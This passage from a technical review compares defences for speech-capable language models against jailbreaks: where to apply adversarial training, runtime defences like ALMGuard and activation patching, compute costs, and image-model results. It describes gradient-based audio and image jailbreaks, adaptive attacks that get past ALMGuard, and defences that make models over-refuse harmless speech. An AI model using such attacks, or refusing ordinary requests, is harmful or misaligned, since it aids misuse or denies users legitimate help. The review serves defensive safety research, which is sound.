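The averages differ little, but the effect of speech varies widely between models. Speech raised the rate by only 0.4 to 3.2 points in eight of the twelve. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 became far less safe, while Spirit LM and SpeechGPT, another token-based model, appeared safer. Peng and colleagues attribute this apparent safety to the two models' poor handling of audio.

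LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both use Whisper large-v3 as their encoder, so the choice of encoder alone cannot explain why one lost most of its refusals and the other almost none. Peng and colleagues plotted the backbone's last-layer representations of harmless, harmful and jailbreak requests. In LLaMA-Omni, the typed requests formed separate groups, but the spoken ones fell into a single cluster whatever their intent. In Qwen2-Audio, the spoken requests also formed separate groups.

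Peng and colleagues conclude that text safety training carries over only partially to audio, and that models trained on interleaved text and audio tokens generalise better. The evidence for discrete tokens is weak because it rests largely on GLM-4-Voice's nearly equal text and spoken rates, and two other tables in the same paper list its spoken rate as 26.4% instead of 19.5%. Qwen2-Audio uses continuous features, yet its gap between text and speech is smaller than GLM-4-Voice's under either figure.

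A gap in refusals between typed and spoken requests may still come from changes to the backbone's weights. Training the backbone on helpful spoken conversations may teach it to comply whenever it receives audio, while it continues to refuse typed requests. This explanation can't apply to Freeze-Omni, because its language model stayed frozen, and its gap on plain requests was only 3.2 points.

The frozen backbone was much less protective when a spoken request came with misleading context. One attack puts up to three examples of harmful questions with harmful answers before the request. It never succeeded against Freeze-Omni when typed, but it succeeded for 98.4% of requests when spoken. The comparison is imperfect because Freeze-Omni accepts text only as part of its system prompt, and a model may treat instructions there differently. Even so, a backbone that refuses nearly all plain spoken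 requests can still comply with harmful ones when the audio is longer or more unusual.

A change of language can have a similar effect. Qwen2-Audio answered 7.3% of the harmful requests in English speech but 27.2% in Portuguese and 25.2% in Korean. Most models answered fewer in other languages, and the twelve-model average was lower in all nine of them than in English. Peng and colleagues attribute this decrease to limited non-English training data. They did not test typed requests in those languages, so the language rather than the sound could have caused Qwen2-Audio's increase. A developer who checks refusals only in English could miss the increase.

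### What survives at each placement

If a developer trains only the encoder or only the adapter, prompts without audio get exactly the same answers as before, because they never pass through the changed weights. Some models require an audio input even for typed questions, and Peng and colleagues gave those models a second of silence. That silence does pass through the changed weights, so the developer has to recheck these models' typed refusals too.

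Refusals of spoken requests have no such guarantee. Feature matching puts requests with a small refusal margin at risk first, and it does not fix the original model's failures on clean speech.

Training the encoder or adapter with a loss on the final answer can repair such failures, because it pushes them towards features that make the frozen backbone refuse. But it can also make the model refuse harmless speech. The final layer of a typical adapter adds a constant vector, called a bias, to every position in the sequence. If all the training examples call for a refusal, the optimiser can adjust this bias until the backbone refuses all audio input. The training data therefore needs to include harmless recordings with helpful answers, even though the backbone is frozen.

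Training the backbone also puts its refusals of typed prompts at risk. With LoRA, a developer can keep the added weights separate from the original ones and switch them off for prompts without audio, which restores the original behaviour on those prompts exactly. This doesn't help with prompts that combine speech and text.

The harmless examples that keep a model helpful can also weaken its refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* tested three models with four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. Fine-tuning on harmless audio raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%. That maximum comes from recordings filtered by proximity, presumably to harmful content, so a random selection may do less damage. The main source of vulnerability also depended on the encoder's architecture, so a data mix that is safe for one audio model may be unsafe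 for another.

### Refusals of undisturbed speech after adversarial training

In experiments by Alexos and colleagues, adversarial training did not reduce refusals of ordinary harmful speech. The table gives safety rates in percent without any attack. The last column is for text-only versions of the backbones, which had their own safety tuning.

| Backbone | Base speech model | Ordinary safety tuning | Adversarial training | Text-only backbone |
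|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 48.4 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| 3B | 59.1 | 97.0 | 100 | 97.8 |

Ordinary safety tuning brought most of the improvement. For the 3B model, the rates correspond to 39, 64 and 66 safe responses out of 66, so adversarial training added only two safe responses beyond ordinary tuning. The other five percentages in the table do not correspond to whole numbers out of 66, so their sample size is unclear and small differences between the columns mean little.

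Alexos and colleagues conclude that adding speech did not degrade the safety of the text-only models. This is consistent with the results for the adversarially trained models, but the base models were about 40 points less safe than the text-only backbones. That gap cannot be attributed to speech, because the base models had no safety tuning. Testing the base models' own backbones with typed requests would have shown how much of the gap was due to the sound.

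The study also doesn't report how often the models refuse harmless questions, so over-refusal could account for part of the high safety rates. It does report how many responses were relevant to the question, but only for harmful requests under attack, where a refusal may well count as relevant.

The training data could cause over-refusal. According to the paper's description, ordinary safety tuning ran for 100 epochs on harmful recordings alone, so nothing in that stage penalised a model for refusing everything. The helpful epochs in adversarial training should limit the problem, but only the harmful recordings were perturbed. A model trained this way might refuse a harmless question just because the recording is perturbed.

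The two kinds of recording also came from different speech synthesisers, an in-house system for the helpful questions and XTTS and Bark for the harmful ones, including the 66 test requests. The model could have learned to refuse anything spoken in an XTTS or Bark voice, and those refusals would have counted as safe responses in the test. Alexos and colleagues could have checked for both shortcuts by having XTTS and Bark read harmless questions, with and without perturbations, and counting the refusals.

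### Triggering refusals without changing any weights

Some defences act only when the model runs and change none of its weights. They cannot damage refusals through the weights, so they are a useful comparison for all the placements. Their effects on harmless speech vary widely.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, add one fixed pattern to the spectrogram of every recording. They start from the assumption that a safety-trained model already has input patterns that make it refuse, and they search for one with gradients. With $S(x)$ for the spectrogram of an attacked recording, $b$ for a mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the search solves

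$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(f(S(x)+b\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{ref}}\big)\big],\qquad \|b\odot\delta\|_\infty\le 0.5.$$

This is the reverse of a jailbreak, since it uses the gradient to find a change to the sound that makes the model more likely to refuse. The search used 50 harmful spoken requests and three attack methods, and produced a 30-second pattern that works for every input.

The mask limits the damage to ordinary speech. For each frequency band $i$, Jin and colleagues measured the average gradient of the refusal loss, $g_i^{\text{ref}}$, and of a transcription loss, $g_i^{\text{asr}}$. They kept the 48 of 128 bands with the highest ratio $g_i^{\text{ref}}/g_i^{\text{asr}}$. A band with gradients of 0.6 and 0.2 has a ratio of 3, while one with gradients of 0.9 and 0.9 has a ratio of only 1, which means that changing it would disturb transcription as much as it would encourage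 refusal.

Across four models and six attacks, ALMGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%. It worked best against optimised sounds. AdvWave's success rate fell from 53.5% to 4.6%, and the rate for an attack not used in the search fell from 29.3% to 1.9%. It did little against spoken requests reworded to be persuasive, which succeeded 36.0% of the time, down from 41.2%.

In Qwen2-Audio, the word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 6.85% to 8.70%, and the score for conversation about audio fell from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. Without the mask, the word error rate would have been 26.85%. In another model, Lyra-Base, both measures improved slightly.

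ALMGuard gave much weaker protection against an attacker who knew its pattern and included it while optimising the attack. In LLaMA-Omni, it lowered AdvWave's success rate from 78.1% to only 66.2% against this attacker, compared with 2.9% against one who did not account for the pattern. Jin and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk from new attacks, but it assumes the pattern is chosen independently of the training examples, and ALMGuard optimises its pattern on them.

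In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a simpler defence called Self-Reminder, which prompts the model to respond responsibly, raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on ordinary speech from 6.85% to 33.12%. They suspect that the model refused to transcribe harmless recordings. They did not count these refusals, but the explanation is plausible because Feng and colleagues found that a defensive prompt nearly tripled refusals of benign requests. Self-Reminder barely affected Lyra-Base, whose error rate rose from 9.03% to 9.23%, so developers have to measure over-refusal in each model separately.

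Screening the model's answers after it writes them reduces usefulness less. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard, a separate model that screens responses, cut the rate of harmful answers to spoken requests that used no jailbreak from 21.5% to 0.4%, with little effect on question answering. Averaged over these requests and eight jailbreak methods, the rate was 35.7% with the filter and 53.7% without it.

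*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) ranks individual neurons by how much their activations differ between clean and attacked recordings. When the model runs, the method replaces the activations of the most affected neurons with those from a cleaner version of the same recording. The paper tests this activation patching in Qwen2-Audio, in either the encoder or the backbone.

| Defence | Attacks stopped (%) | Conversation score (of 10) | Word error rate (%) |
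|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 | 2.64 |
| Noise removal alone | 99.2 | 6.28 | 3.40 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9 | 6.41 | 2.86 |
| Patching 10% of backbone neurons | 98.5 | 6.83 | 3.54 |

Patching the backbone preserved conversation quality best, although transcription became slightly worse. The safety gain over noise removal was negligible or negative.

The safety and usefulness figures for patching come from different set-ups. To measure safety, Djanibekov and colleagues copied activations from the original recording without the attack, which a defender would not have. To measure usefulness, they copied activations from a denoised version. They also computed the attacks on the undefended model, so the table does not show how well patching would work against an attacker who optimises through it. Patching roughly triples the compute needed to run the model.

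The unrealistic safety test helps in choosing where to apply adversarial training. Patching clean activations into the encoder restored nearly all the refusals without changing the backbone, and it does directly what feature matching is meant to achieve through training. The weights that produce refusals were still intact, and the attack had worked by changing the features. Random noise, unlike the attack, produced no successful jailbreaks.

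These results depend on how Djanibekov and colleagues recognised a refusal. They searched the responses for set phrases such as "Sure" and "I'm sorry", and found that LLaMA-Omni answered none of their harmful requests in clean speech. Peng and colleagues, who used different requests and a language model as judge, found that it gave harmful answers to 58.9% of theirs. A phrase search can misclassify a harmful answer as safe if it doesn't begin with an expected phrase, and can do the same with meaningless output. A developer can therefore compare how well two placements preserve refusals only by using the same requests and the same judge for both.

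## The compute cost on long audio

The compute cost of adversarial training depends mainly on where in the model the attack's loss is computed. How fast that cost grows with recording length also depends on the frame rate of each part of the model and on attention.

### Counting the operations in one attack step

Passing one vector through a layer with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Carrying the gradient back to the layer's input requires another $2N$, so an attack step takes about $4N$ operations per vector.

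Let $N_E$, $N_P$ and $N_F$ be the numbers of weights in the encoder, adapter and backbone. The encoder processes $r_E$ vectors per second of audio, and the backbone receives $r_F$ per second from the adapter, plus $M$ text tokens. For a recording of $T$ seconds, the cost of one step, leaving out attention for the moment, is

$$C_{\text{features}}\approx 4N_E r_E T,$$

$$C_{\text{answer}}\approx 4\big[N_E r_E T+N_P r_F T+N_F(r_F T+M)\big],$$

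$$C_{\text{embeddings}}\approx 4N_F(r_F T+M).$$

The three formulas cover attacks on the encoder's features, the final answer and the backbone's input vectors. Training runs $K$ attack steps before each weight update.

In the smaller Voxtral model, 640 million encoder weights process 50 vectors per second of audio, and 3.6 billion backbone weights process 12.5. For each second of audio, an attack step on the answer therefore takes 128 billion operations in the encoder, about 1 billion in the adapter and 180 billion in the backbone. The encoder holds 15% of these weights but accounts for 41% of the operations, because it processes four times as many vectors. Attacking only its features takes less compute than attacking the answer, but the saving is much smaller than one would expect from the parameter counts. In the larger Voxtral, which has a 22.9-billion-parameter backbone, the encoder's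 share of the operations falls to 10%.

### What freezing weights saves

For a layer that computes $y=Wx$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. The backward pass can compute two products from it: $W^{\top}g$, which is passed back towards the waveform, and $g\,x^{\top}$, which is used to update $W$. The inner attack requires $W^{\top}g$ at every layer the gradient passes through, trained or frozen, but never requires $g\,x^{\top}$. Training only the adapter therefore doesn't reduce the compute needed to attack the final answer.

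Freezing parts of the model saves compute only in the weight update. With $K$ attack steps, training the whole model takes $4K+6$ operations per weight and vector, while training almost none of the weights takes about $4K+4$. This saves 1% with 50 attack steps and 11% with three. The update's backward pass can also stop at the lowest trained part, which saves a little more.

The memory saving is far larger. A common Adam setup needs about 16 bytes for each trained weight, to store the weight in two precisions, its gradient and two running averages. A frozen weight needs 2 bytes. For the smaller Voxtral, this comes to about 68 gigabytes when every part is trainable and about 9 gigabytes when only the adapter is trainable.

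### Ten seconds, thirty seconds and five minutes

The compute counted so far grows in proportion to the length of the recording, but attention compares every vector with every other one, so $n$ vectors require $n^2$ comparisons. In a standard transformer whose vectors are $d$ numbers long, the comparisons in an attack step take about $n/(4d)$ times as much compute as multiplying by the weights. The ratio is half that, $n/(8d)$, in a left-to-right language model, where each position is compared only with earlier ones.

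Voxtral's Whisper encoder represents audio as vectors of 1,280 numbers. Attention adds about 10% to the encoder's compute for a ten-second clip (500 vectors) and 29% for a thirty-second clip (1,500 vectors). OpenAI built Whisper for 30-second windows, and if an encoder processes a longer recording one window at a time, the increase stays at 29%. If an encoder of the same size attended across five minutes at once, it would compare 15,000 vectors, and attention would take nearly three times as much compute as the rest of the encoder.

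The table applies the formula to the smaller Voxtral, in trillions of operations per attack step. The figures are calculated, not measured, and assume 50 text tokens and a backbone width of 3,000, a typical value for a model of this size.

| Attack | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On encoder features, 30-second windows | 1.4 | 4.9 | 49 |
| On encoder features, attention across the whole recording | 1.4 | 4.9 | 149 |
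| On the backbone's input vectors | 2.5 | 6.2 | 63 |
| On the final answer, 30-second windows | 4.0 | 11.2 | 113 |
| On the final answer, attention across the whole recording | 4.0 | 11.2 | 213 |

With windows, five minutes of audio takes about ten times as much compute as thirty seconds, so growth is close to linear. Without windows, an attack on the answer takes nearly twice as much compute, and the encoder accounts for 70% of the total. Backbone attention matters less at these lengths. At five minutes it adds about 16% to the rest of the backbone's compute, and it would equal the rest only at about 32 minutes.

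Very short clips may take more compute than the table shows. The original Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds, and an encoder that does the same performs 4.9 trillion operations on a ten-second clip, as many as on a 30-second one.

A 50-step attack on the answer for one five-minute recording takes about 5,700 trillion operations. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second takes almost a minute to run it, and that covers only one recording in one weight update. The same attack on the thirty-second clip takes about six seconds.

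### Memory for the backward pass

The backward pass computes the gradient using stored intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Freezing a linear layer removes the need to store its input $x$. Attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions still require stored activations, and the total still grows with the length of the recording.

If each layer keeps twelve vectors per position at two bytes per number, a five-minute recording needs about 15 gigabytes of memory for the encoder's 32 layers and 9 for the backbone. The encoder needs more, despite being a much smaller network, again because its frame rate is higher.

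Attention can add far more memory. A simple implementation stores one number for every pair of vectors, for each of the 20 attention heads in each of the encoder's 32 layers. For five minutes of audio, that takes about 29 gigabytes if the audio is processed in windows and 288 if it isn't. Implementations such as FlashAttention compute these numbers in blocks and recompute them during the backward pass instead of storing them. Memory then grows only linearly with sequence length, although the number of operations still grows quadratically.

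Checkpointing reduces the memory used by the other activations by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. In the five-minute example, this cuts 24 gigabytes to about 2, plus the working memory of a single layer. The recomputation amounts to a second forward pass, so every attack step takes about 50% more compute.

Yin and colleagues measured time and memory for different starting points of the attack in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, an image model. One round of attack and weight update took:

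| What the attack disturbs | Seconds | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 263.6 | 66.1 |
| Representations inside the language model | 192.4 | 64.2 |
| Sixteen free input vectors | 38.7 | 57.5 |

The free vectors cut the time by 85% but the memory by only 13%, probably because the model's weights take up most of the memory. An audio version can't be expected to save as much time, because it cannot replace a spoken request with a few free vectors. It could still skip the encoder, which saves about 44% per step in the Voxtral calculation for both the thirty-second and the five-minute recording.

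### How much audio the speech experiment processed

The speech experiment of Alexos and colleagues shows how quickly a small dataset grows under attack. They don't report training time, but their settings allow an estimate in audio-hours, where one hour of speech passing through the model once counts as one. If 50 of the 100 epochs were adversarial, as their description implies, the attack on the larger model processed

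$$50\ \text{epochs}\times 4\ \text{hours}\times 50\ \text{steps}=10{,}000\ \text{audio-hours}.$$

The weight updates on the attacked speech add 200 audio-hours. The other 50 epochs, on 150 hours of helpful speech, come to 7,500, so the four hours of harmful recordings used more compute than the helpful speech did. For the smaller model, with 30 attack steps, the attack comes to 6,000.

Ordinary safety tuning ran for 100 epochs on the same four hours, or 400 audio-hours in total. The adversarial schedule achieved better safety rates but processed about 44 times as much audio. Pretraining on transcription (26 epochs of 960 hours) and question answering (200 epochs of 150 hours) took about 55,000 audio-hours, so the adversarial stage added roughly a third to that total.

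The harmful recordings averaged only about two seconds, which helps explain why eight GPUs with 24 gigabytes each were enough. With 6,600 five-minute recordings instead, the harmful set would total 550 hours, and the same schedule would process 1.4 million audio-hours in the attack alone. Feng and colleagues list the heavy compute needed for fine-tuning as a weakness of training-based defences in general, and long recordings increase it considerably.

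### Fewer attack steps and shorter disturbances

Almost all of the compute scales with the number of PGD steps, so using fewer steps is the obvious way to reduce it. Malik and colleagues tested this in LLaVA. They started with an adversarially pretrained image encoder, trained the adapter and backbone on attacked images with one, three or five PGD steps per update, and tested each model with their strongest attack.

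| Attack steps in training | Captions | Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training of adapter or backbone | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.2 |
| 5 | 42.7 | 29.8 |

The paper labels the results for one, three and five steps as scores on COCO and VQAv2 alone, but the three-step figures match its averages over all the captioning and question-answering datasets. If the update counts as one more pass, five steps take about 50% more compute than three, and they brought no benefit. The small drop in scores from three steps to five may be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The gain from one step to three on question answering is larger and more likely to be real.

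Malik and colleagues also tried adding attacks to LLaVA's earlier training stage, which trains the adapter. The caption score fell from 43.5 to 42.0 and question accuracy rose from 30.2% to 30.7%. They judged the benefit too small to justify the compute.

Cutting the attack to three steps would reduce its processing in the larger speech model from 10,000 audio-hours to 600. But the attack Alexos and colleagues use has no projection, so with its current step size, three steps could move a sample by only 0.003, compared with 0.05 for fifty. Reaching 0.05 in three steps would require steps of about 0.017, which follow the gradient much more coarsely. The image result also depends on a robust encoder, and Malik and colleagues found that the same training made a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder worse.

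On long audio, a developer can also disturb only part of the recording. If the attack changes one 30-second window out of ten, the encoder can process the other nine once and store their features, which reduces a step on the answer from 113 trillion operations to about 68 trillion. If the disturbed window comes last, just before the text, the backbone can also store its results for the preceding audio, and the step takes about 13 trillion. This suits a spoken request at the end of a long recording. Disturbing a single window leaves out attacks that spread over all five minutes, so the developer would still have to test against those.

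### The price of a robust speech encoder

Zhang and colleagues trained the first stage of ROSETok on a dataset of about 96,700 hours. They report that this took about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours. This stage used random noise, so the figure does not show how much compute an inner attack on that much speech would need. It is also unclear whether training covered the whole dataset. It ran for 200,000 steps with 128 recordings each, which is one full pass only if the recordings averaged almost 14 seconds, and the paper doesn't give their length.

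The attacked recordings for the second stage took a lot of compute by comparison. T-SemAttack takes 500 steps and ran for 21.8 times the length of the audio on one RTX 4090 GPU. At that speed, a five-minute recording takes 109 minutes. LibriSpeech recordings average about 12 seconds, so preparing the 2,000 attacked utterances, fewer than seven hours of speech, would have taken roughly 150 GPU-hours. That is close to the total for the main training run, though on a slower GPU.

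Zhang and colleagues credit part of T-SemAttack's speed to attacking encoders instead of a whole recognition system. T-SemAttack was only slightly faster than E2E-VGuard, an earlier attack that includes a recogniser's transcription loss and took 26.8 times the audio's length. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skipping the recogniser's later parts.

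Zhang and colleagues also write that they believe defending only the language model takes more time and money, but they did not measure this. Yin and colleagues trained an image model with SafeMLLM, which works on the language backbone, in only about four hours on one A100 GPU. They started from a finished model and used 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a tokenizer from scratch. Backbone training can therefore be inexpensive, but these results don't show which approach is cheaper for speech.

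### When a shared encoder pays for itself

An encoder's training cost occurs once, while backbone training has to be repeated for every model. Let $A$ be the cost of training the robust encoder, $c$ the cost of fitting and testing it in each model, and $B$ the cost of adversarially training one model directly. With $m$ models, the shared encoder is cheaper when

$$A+mc<mB,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{A}{B-c}\quad\text{if } B>c.$$

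If a developer trains the smaller Voxtral's encoder by feature matching, with ten attack steps and two passes over 960 hours of speech, training is equivalent to processing 23,040 audio-hours. This total counts the clean target and the weight update as two more steps, since they take about as much compute. At the operation counts for 30-second clips, training the encoder would take about 14 quintillion operations. Training the whole model on the schedule of Alexos and colleagues, at 17,700 audio-hours, would take about 24 quintillion. If $c$ is negligible, training the encoder takes less compute even for a single model.

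Training a robust encoder on 10,000 hours of speech would save compute overall only if at least six models used it. With a dataset of ROSETok's size, it would take at least 58 models. The amount of speech needed to make an encoder robust therefore matters more than the saving per attack step, and no audio study has established how much is needed.

A new encoder may also require retraining each adapter and backbone. If this retraining takes half as much compute as adversarial training, the break-even point in the 10,000-hour example moves from six models to twelve. If it takes as much compute as adversarial training, sharing the encoder never saves compute. If each model needs its own robust encoder, the developer uses $A$ compute for every model.

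## Which placement stops gradient-based jailbreaks

A brief search found no audio experiment in which different parts of one model were adversarially trained and each version was then attacked with gradients, though one may exist. The closest comparison used an image model and measured spoiled captions and wrong answers instead of jailbreaks. A robust encoder provided most of the protection in that comparison. Training the backbone to refuse has worked well against jailbreaks of image models, even with an ordinary encoder.

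### What a fair comparison needs

Feng and colleagues point out that studies of audio jailbreaks use such different models, prompts and attack budgets that comparing them directly isn't feasible. To compare placements, a developer would train every version from the same starting model, with the same harmful requests, refusals and harmless recordings, and vary only which weights the training updates.

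Each version needs its own attack, with gradients computed through every part that runs in the deployed model. An attack computed on the undefended model and reused on the others would favour whichever version had changed most. All versions also need the same perturbation limit, measured on the same waveform scale.

The attack has to run until further steps no longer lower the safety rate. A weak attack can distort the comparison even when every model faces the same attack. In tests by Malik and colleagues at 8/255, a single 100-step attack left LLaVA with a captioning score of 64.1 with the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L and 39.0 with FARE. Their strongest attack, at the same limit, lowered these scores to 41.6 and 13.0, which raised the ratio between them from 1.6 to 3.2.

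One attack loss may not be enough either. An attack on the final answer directly targets the failure that matters, but the search can get stuck. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked the audio input of models that process video, sound and text. Attacks on the audio encoder's output consistently did better than attacks on the final output, the attention or the hidden states, and one encoder attack succeeded 89% of the time. These attacks caused wrong answers rather than jailbreaks, but they suggest that a test should include losses on both the encoder's output and the final answer.

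A request should count as safe only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 requests, including 10 in common, the safety rate is 50%, not the 70% measured for each attack alone.

Two checks can reveal a poorly optimised attack. Raising the perturbation limit should not make the attack less successful, because the larger limit still permits every perturbation the smaller one did. A gradient attack should also beat random noise of the same size. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence that steers a model's activations, PGD with a limit of 0.005 succeeded on 24.4% of requests to an undefended Qwen2-Audio, while Gaussian noise with a typical amplitude of 0.01 succeeded on 27.2%. The noise was at least twice as large, so this doesn't prove that the PGD attack was weak, but a test with noise of equal size would be worth running.

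If the deployed system adds noise to its own input, the attack has to account for that noise. Malik and colleagues found that random noise made an ordinary LLaVA, which had almost no robustness, roughly as robust as robust models. The benefit held when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image, but they caution that it doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker.

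### Training above an ordinary encoder and a robust one

Malik and colleagues ran the main placement experiment on the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used attacked images instead of clean ones in LLaVA's second training stage, which updates the adapter and the backbone. The attack that produced these images took three steps, was limited to 4/255, and used gradients through the whole model to make the correct answer less likely.

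The experiments used the ordinary CLIP encoder and AdvXLCLIP-L, both frozen. The table shows average scores for captions and questions, with the strongest attack at 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training of adapter and backbone | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | Below 1 | 36.5 | Below 1 |
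| AdvXLCLIP-L | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With the ordinary encoder, the training nearly halved the clean captioning score and did not improve robustness. Even under the weaker test, the single 100-step attack at 4/255, the captioning score was 3.3 after the training and 9.6 without it.

With the robust encoder, the same training helped a little and had little downside. Scores under the strongest attack rose on all six datasets, so the improvement is probably real even though the paper reports no repeated runs. But the robust encoder accounts for most of the total gain over the ordinary model under attack, about 95% for captioning and 86% for question answering.

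The adapter's output suggests why the encoder matters so much. The features of clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 in the ordinary model and about 0.95 in the model with the robust encoder and adversarial training. A backbone that receives features from ordinary CLIP therefore has to learn correct captions from features that may no longer describe the picture, and it may learn to guess.

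The training objective could also have contributed to the loss of clean quality. The objective Malik and colleagues write down contains only attacked images, so it does not directly preserve the model's answers to clean ones. This matters less with a robust encoder, because its features for clean and attacked images are nearly the same.

Updating the robust encoder along with the adapter and backbone made the model less robust. The captioning score under the strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 the model scored with no adversarial training after the encoder's pretraining. Under the single attack at 8/255, the score fell from 65.3 to 59.3. Clean performance was slightly higher.

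Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of the full model works best when it doesn't update the encoder. A narrower explanation for their result is that a short training run with a three-step attack overwrote some of what the encoder had learned in much longer pretraining. They don't report a separate learning rate for the encoder, and a lower one might have prevented this.

The experiment also can't separate the adapter's contribution from the backbone's. Every adversarially trained version updates both in the final stage, so there is no result for adversarially training the adapter alone.

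### Adversarial training at both stages

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained an image encoder and then a whole LLaVA model against attacks. They pretrained the encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on images altered to match the wrong captions. Pretraining covered about 5.8 billion samples and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

The second phase trained the model to predict the right next word on images that the attack had altered to make it predict the wrong one. It updated the adapter, the backbone (through LoRA) and the encoder, whose learning rate was one twentieth of the base rate. Wang and colleagues trained one version with three attack steps at 4/255 and another with five steps at 8/255. The table averages their results on two captioning and two question-answering datasets, with test attacks at 8/255.

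| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE encoder, ordinary LLaVA training | 84.7 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 12.5 |
| ΔCLIP encoder, ordinary LLaVA training | 100.1 | 60.5 | 58.8 | 29.4 |
| ΔCLIP, then adversarial training at 4/255 | 97.3 | 63.5 | 58.6 | 31.7 |
| ΔCLIP, then adversarial training at 8/255 | 87.3 | 63.2 | 53.9 | 37.5 |

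Here too, most of the robustness came from the encoder. ΔCLIP is a larger network than FARE, so its advantage may come partly from its size. The second phase added about 3 points on captions and 2 to 8 on questions. The stronger version improved performance on attacked questions most, but it lost almost 13 points on clean captions.

Wang and colleagues also tried the second phase with the ordinary CLIP encoder and got a "completely crashed model". Two research groups have now found that this kind of training fails on top of an ordinary image encoder.

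Their results agree less on whether to update a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues updated theirs slowly and the model became more robust, whereas Malik and colleagues found that updating the encoder did harm. But *Double Visual Defense* reports no results with the encoder frozen during the second phase, so freezing it might have worked even better.

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the model write an exact sentence, which is closer to a jailbreak because the attacker needs particular words rather than any wrong answer. They used six target sentences with ten pictures each, and 5,000 attack steps. At a limit of 16/255, the attack succeeded every time against ordinary LLaVA and 65% of the time against the FARE version. It succeeded 20% of the time after adversarial training at 4/255 and 3.3% after training at 8/255.

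Results for one target sentence, an insult beginning "You are too stupid", suggest what the second phase adds. With ΔCLIP and ordinary LLaVA training, the attack produced the insult for nine of the ten pictures. Adversarial training at 4/255 reduced this to five, and at 8/255 to none. Training against the final answer may have blocked attacks that the robust encoder did not. Ten pictures are too few to estimate how often this happens.

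These results depend on the measure of success. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful if the target sentence didn't appear, even if the model described the picture wrongly. By this measure, the TeCoA version did better than FARE at 16/255, with an attack success rate of 26.7%. But at 4/255, where neither model produced any target sentence, TeCoA's captions scored 65.2 and FARE's 80.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA gains robustness partly by relying less on the image. To detect this problem, an audio test needs to include harmless recordings with the same disturbances.

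The attack's set-up also matters. At a limit of 8/255, Wang and colleagues' attack on the FARE version succeeded only 1.7% of the time, but Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks on their FARE version were largely successful at the same limit. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps instead of 5,000, different target sentences and a version of FARE retrained for larger images, any of which could have contributed to the different result.

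### White-box jailbreaks of the image models

Malik and colleagues tested jailbreaks separately from captions and questions. They used VisualAdv, a white-box attack that optimises an image to make a model produce harmful text, and paired the attacked images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to draw out toxic language. They scored the responses with the Detoxify classifier. The table gives the number of responses with at least one toxic attribute at each perturbation limit.

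| Model | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary LLaVA training | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially trained adapter and backbone | 196 | 252 | 261 |

AdvXLCLIP-L cut the number of toxic responses by more than half against perturbations of up to 16/255, although neither its pretraining nor the later training of LLaVA taught the model to refuse jailbreaks. It also remained effective against much larger perturbations. FARE, which was trained on perturbations of up to 4/255, did worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255.

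Adversarial training of the adapter and backbone prevented only another 10 to 21 toxic responses. With about 1,200 prompts, a difference of up to about 35 could easily be chance if the two sets of responses were independent. All three comparisons showed a reduction, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't establish that the extra training helps against jailbreaks.

The attack also fails one of the checks for a well-optimised attack, because the number of toxic responses for ordinary CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the perturbation limit rose from 16/255 to 64/255. VisualAdv doesn't directly maximise the number of toxic responses to these prompts, so some fluctuation is normal, but the drop suggests the attack had not reached its full strength. The paper doesn't report how many steps the attack used.

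The counts are weak evidence about refusals, because Detoxify detects offensive language and could miss politely worded instructions for something dangerous. The table also has no results for clean images, and some of these prompts might produce toxic text without any attack. It leaves out the two placements that did badly on captions (adversarial training above ordinary CLIP, and training that also updates the robust encoder), so their effect on jailbreaks remains unknown.

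### Why speech training worked without a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues call robust visual representations "a strict prerequisite" for adversarial training of the whole model. But Alexos and colleagues made their speech models safer under attack without reporting a robust encoder.

The most plausible explanation is that refusing is easier to learn than captioning. If an attack gives pictures of a cat and a dog the same features, no backbone can caption both correctly. But the backbone can refuse two harmful spoken requests even when an attack gives them the same features, because it doesn't need to know which one it received.

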